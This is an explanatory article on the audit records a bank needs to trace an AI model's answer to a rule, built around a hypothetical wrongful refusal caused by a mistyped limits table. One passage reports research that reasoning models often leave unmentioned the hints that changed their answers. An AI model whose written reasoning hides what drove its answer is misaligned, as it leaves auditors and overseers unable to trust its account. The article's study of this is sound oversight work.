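FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that brokers using generative AI consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. This is not a requirement, but FINRA's existing recordkeeping rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool.

Recording prompts, outputs and the model version helps, but the bank needs more to trace an answer to a rule. The other records it needs depend on where the rule is stored.

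| Where the rule sits | What to record | Example of a fault this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text sent, including tool descriptions and anything other software added; its version and approver | Another program restored an old instruction |
| Retrieved documents | The search and date filter; each passage with its version, validity dates and rank; the state of the index; the embedding model | The search returned an expired fee schedule |
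| Weights | The exact model version and any adapter; the policy text and examples used in training | The supplier put a new model behind an old name |
| Checker | The version of the program or model; its policy; the facts it received; its verdict | The checker still had the 60-day limit |

Every record also needs the time, the answer, any action the assistant took, and the sampling settings, including the temperature and the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

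The embedding model is easy to forget. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose supplier upgrades such a model. The fund's results shift without setting off any alert, because no single component is broken. At the bank, an upgrade could change which fee schedule ranks first even if nobody had edited the documents.

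Probably few firms keep records this detailed. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclose using AI report a formal policy for governing it. A firm can also have such a policy without keeping these records.

### The record of one wrong refusal

On 10 May 2027 the assistant wrongly refuses the dispute about the fee from 2 March because of the typing error in the limits table. The bank's record of the answer might look like this.

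| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 10 May 2027, 14:07:31 UTC |
| Facts used | Fee charged 2 March 2027, from the account ledger; dispute raised 10 May 2027; 69 days |
| Approved reading | Memo 12, signed by legal on 15 January 2027: 90 days for fees charged from 1 March |
| Limit applied | 60 days, from row 2 of the limits table as it stood on 10 May |
| Entered and approved by | Employee 0412 and employee 0377, both on 20 January 2027 |
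| Prompt | Version 31, fingerprint 9f3c71; approved by compliance on 22 February 2027 |
| Passage retrieved | 2020 fee schedule, section 4; valid for fees charged from 1 January 2020 to 31 March 2027 |
| Model | Supplier's fixed version of 4 February 2027; no adapter |
| Sampling | Temperature 0, seed 42 |
| Checker | Fee program 3.2; received 2 March and 10 May; verdict: refuse |
| Answer | Too late to dispute, because the limit is 60 days; full text in the message store |
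| Action | None |

An auditor can find the cause by comparing two entries. The memo gives March fees 90 days, but the passage is marked as valid only until the end of March. The model followed the passage it received, and the checker passed the answer because its limit came from the same faulty table. The mistake was made on 20 January, when one employee typed the wrong date and another approved it, so rewriting the prompt or retraining the model would have wasted time.

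If the record left out the approved reading, the rest would be consistent and the refusal would look correct. A purely technical log is more likely to lack this entry than any other, because the memo is in the legal department's files, not in the software.

The record refers to prompt version 31 instead of repeating its text. This saves space, but someone could edit the stored prompt without changing its version number. The fingerprint, a code that software computes from the text, makes such an edit detectable because changing even one character would almost certainly produce a different code.

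### Running the same case again

An auditor may want to replay the case by running it again from the record to see whether it gives the same answer. This works well for the fee program but is much less certain for the language model.

*LLM Output Drift*, published by two IBM researchers in November 2025, tested how often models give identical outputs when they repeat a financial task. Five models answered questions about the annual reports of three American banks, wrote short client messages and turned questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. The table shows the percentage of identical outputs at temperature 0.

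| Model | Questions about reports | Client messages | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56 | 88 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

At temperature 0.2, Qwen's answers about the reports were identical in only 56 percent of runs, but every model except GPT-OSS still produced the same database queries each time. Short outputs in a strict format seem easier to reproduce than prose. Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched, so GPT-OSS's low score doesn't mean its facts or figures changed that often.

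The researchers recommend models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work and call the 120-billion-parameter model non-compliant. Their experiment is too small to support this. Even if a model gives identical output in all 16 runs, its true rate of identical output could be as low as 81 percent. Qwen ran on a local computer and the other four models on IBM's cloud, and no model ran on both, so the results can't separate the effect of a model from that of the system serving it. The researchers also acknowledge that repeatable answers aren't necessarily correct, and a small model may give the same wrong limit every time.

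*LLM Output Drift* cites work by the company Thinking Machines Lab that also suggests size isn't the real obstacle. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the company sent one prompt to a model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. It traced the variation to batching, because the number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round at each step, so a different order gives a very slightly different total, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

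The company rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 completions came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to generate 1,000 short texts from 26 seconds to 42. The company attributed much of the slowdown to software it had not yet optimized, so the slowdown could shrink. But a bank that rents a model needs the supplier to make this change.

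The supplier's software can also have faults that the bank's record wouldn't show. *LLM Output Drift* mentions one that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which an error in compiling the sampling code caused random anomalies in Claude's answers, but only at certain batch sizes. A customer's log from that time could contain the right prompt, model name and settings and still not show the cause.

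Once the supplier retires the model, the bank can't replay the answer. Rule 17a-4 (eCFR) deals with an older form of this problem. Brokers produce reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts, and they can either keep these reports for 18 months or recreate them on request. If a broker has changed its computer system and can't recreate a report in its original format, it must explain each change that affected the report. If it can't recreate the report in any form, it must provide the settings that produced it. The bank can follow the same approach by saving the original answer and all the settings, so that it can prove what it told the customer without a replay.

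### Which rule the model used

A logged prompt shows which rule was available to the model, but not which rule it used. Suppose the assistant received the 60-day passage and answered "60 days". It may have taken the limit from the passage, or it may have repeated the American limit for card disputes, which is also 60 days and was probably in its training data.

The bank can test this by changing the passage and asking again. It could replace 60 with 75, a limit the model is unlikely to have learned, and run the case 20 times with each version of the passage. If the answers switch to 75, the model is relying on the passage. If they stay at 60, the number is coming from its training or another part of the prompt. The bank only has to compare how often each limit appears, so it needs the same model version but not an exact replay. The test shows how the model tends to behave in this situation,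 which is not quite proof of what happened on 10 May.

A model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for these records because it can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, and a model instructed to cite the bank's policy would probably mention it more often than these models mentioned the hints. Still, the assistant might refuse a dispute because of an outdated passage and give a different reason. OpenAI similarly warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may not reflect its policy.

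Written reasoning is therefore worth saving as a clue to errors such as a misread date, but it doesn't prove which rule the model applied. FINRA adds that when agents work through many steps, the outcome becomes hard to trace or explain. For these agents, the bank should log each tool request and result, since software can record them as they happen without relying on the model's account. The evidence is strongest when the fee program makes the decision, because its code and the row it read fully determine the limit.

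### Limits on what a bank can keep

Detailed records contain a lot of personal information about customers. Someone disputing a fee may mention an illness or a divorce, and the prompt may include the customer's recent transactions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, although a legal duty to keep a record can override a customer's request to delete it. FINRA warns that AI agents working with sensitive data may store or disclose it unintentionally.

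The bank can reduce the conflict by storing the customer's messages separately from the information about rules. When the retention period ends, it deletes the messages and anything that identifies the customer, but keeps the rule versions, dates and verdicts. It can then still count how many refusals relied on row 2, but it can no longer check whether the model picked the fee that the customer meant, because that depends on the customer's words. The bank should also keep prompt version 31 for at least as long as it keeps the last answer that relied on it.

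Leaving the logs with the AI supplier is risky because the supplier may delete them on its own schedule. Brokers also face a legal obstacle, since a third party that maintains a broker's required records has to give the SEC a written undertaking to let it examine them. The SEC accepts a lighter undertaking from cloud services, but only if the broker can reach the records without the supplier's help. A broker that had to ask the supplier to send or decrypt its logs would not qualify.

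### What AI developers disclose, and the new auditors

Outsiders have far less information about which rules shaped a model's behavior than an auditor with the bank's record has. They can see when a published system prompt or the Model Spec changed, but generally not who approved the change or what the tests found. DRR's users can look up the working group's decision behind a line of code, but no comparable record exists for the public documents that guide AI models.

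Outside auditors might eventually get that access. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines are for carrying out commitments the companies made to the White House in September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

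The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards, so the auditors may begin without an agreed list of controls to test. The standards could also concentrate on security or dangerous capabilities and leave out changes to behavioral rules. If they do cover these changes, an auditor could pick one revision of the Model Spec and ask OpenAI for the approved text, the first model trained on it, the test results and the date that model reached users.
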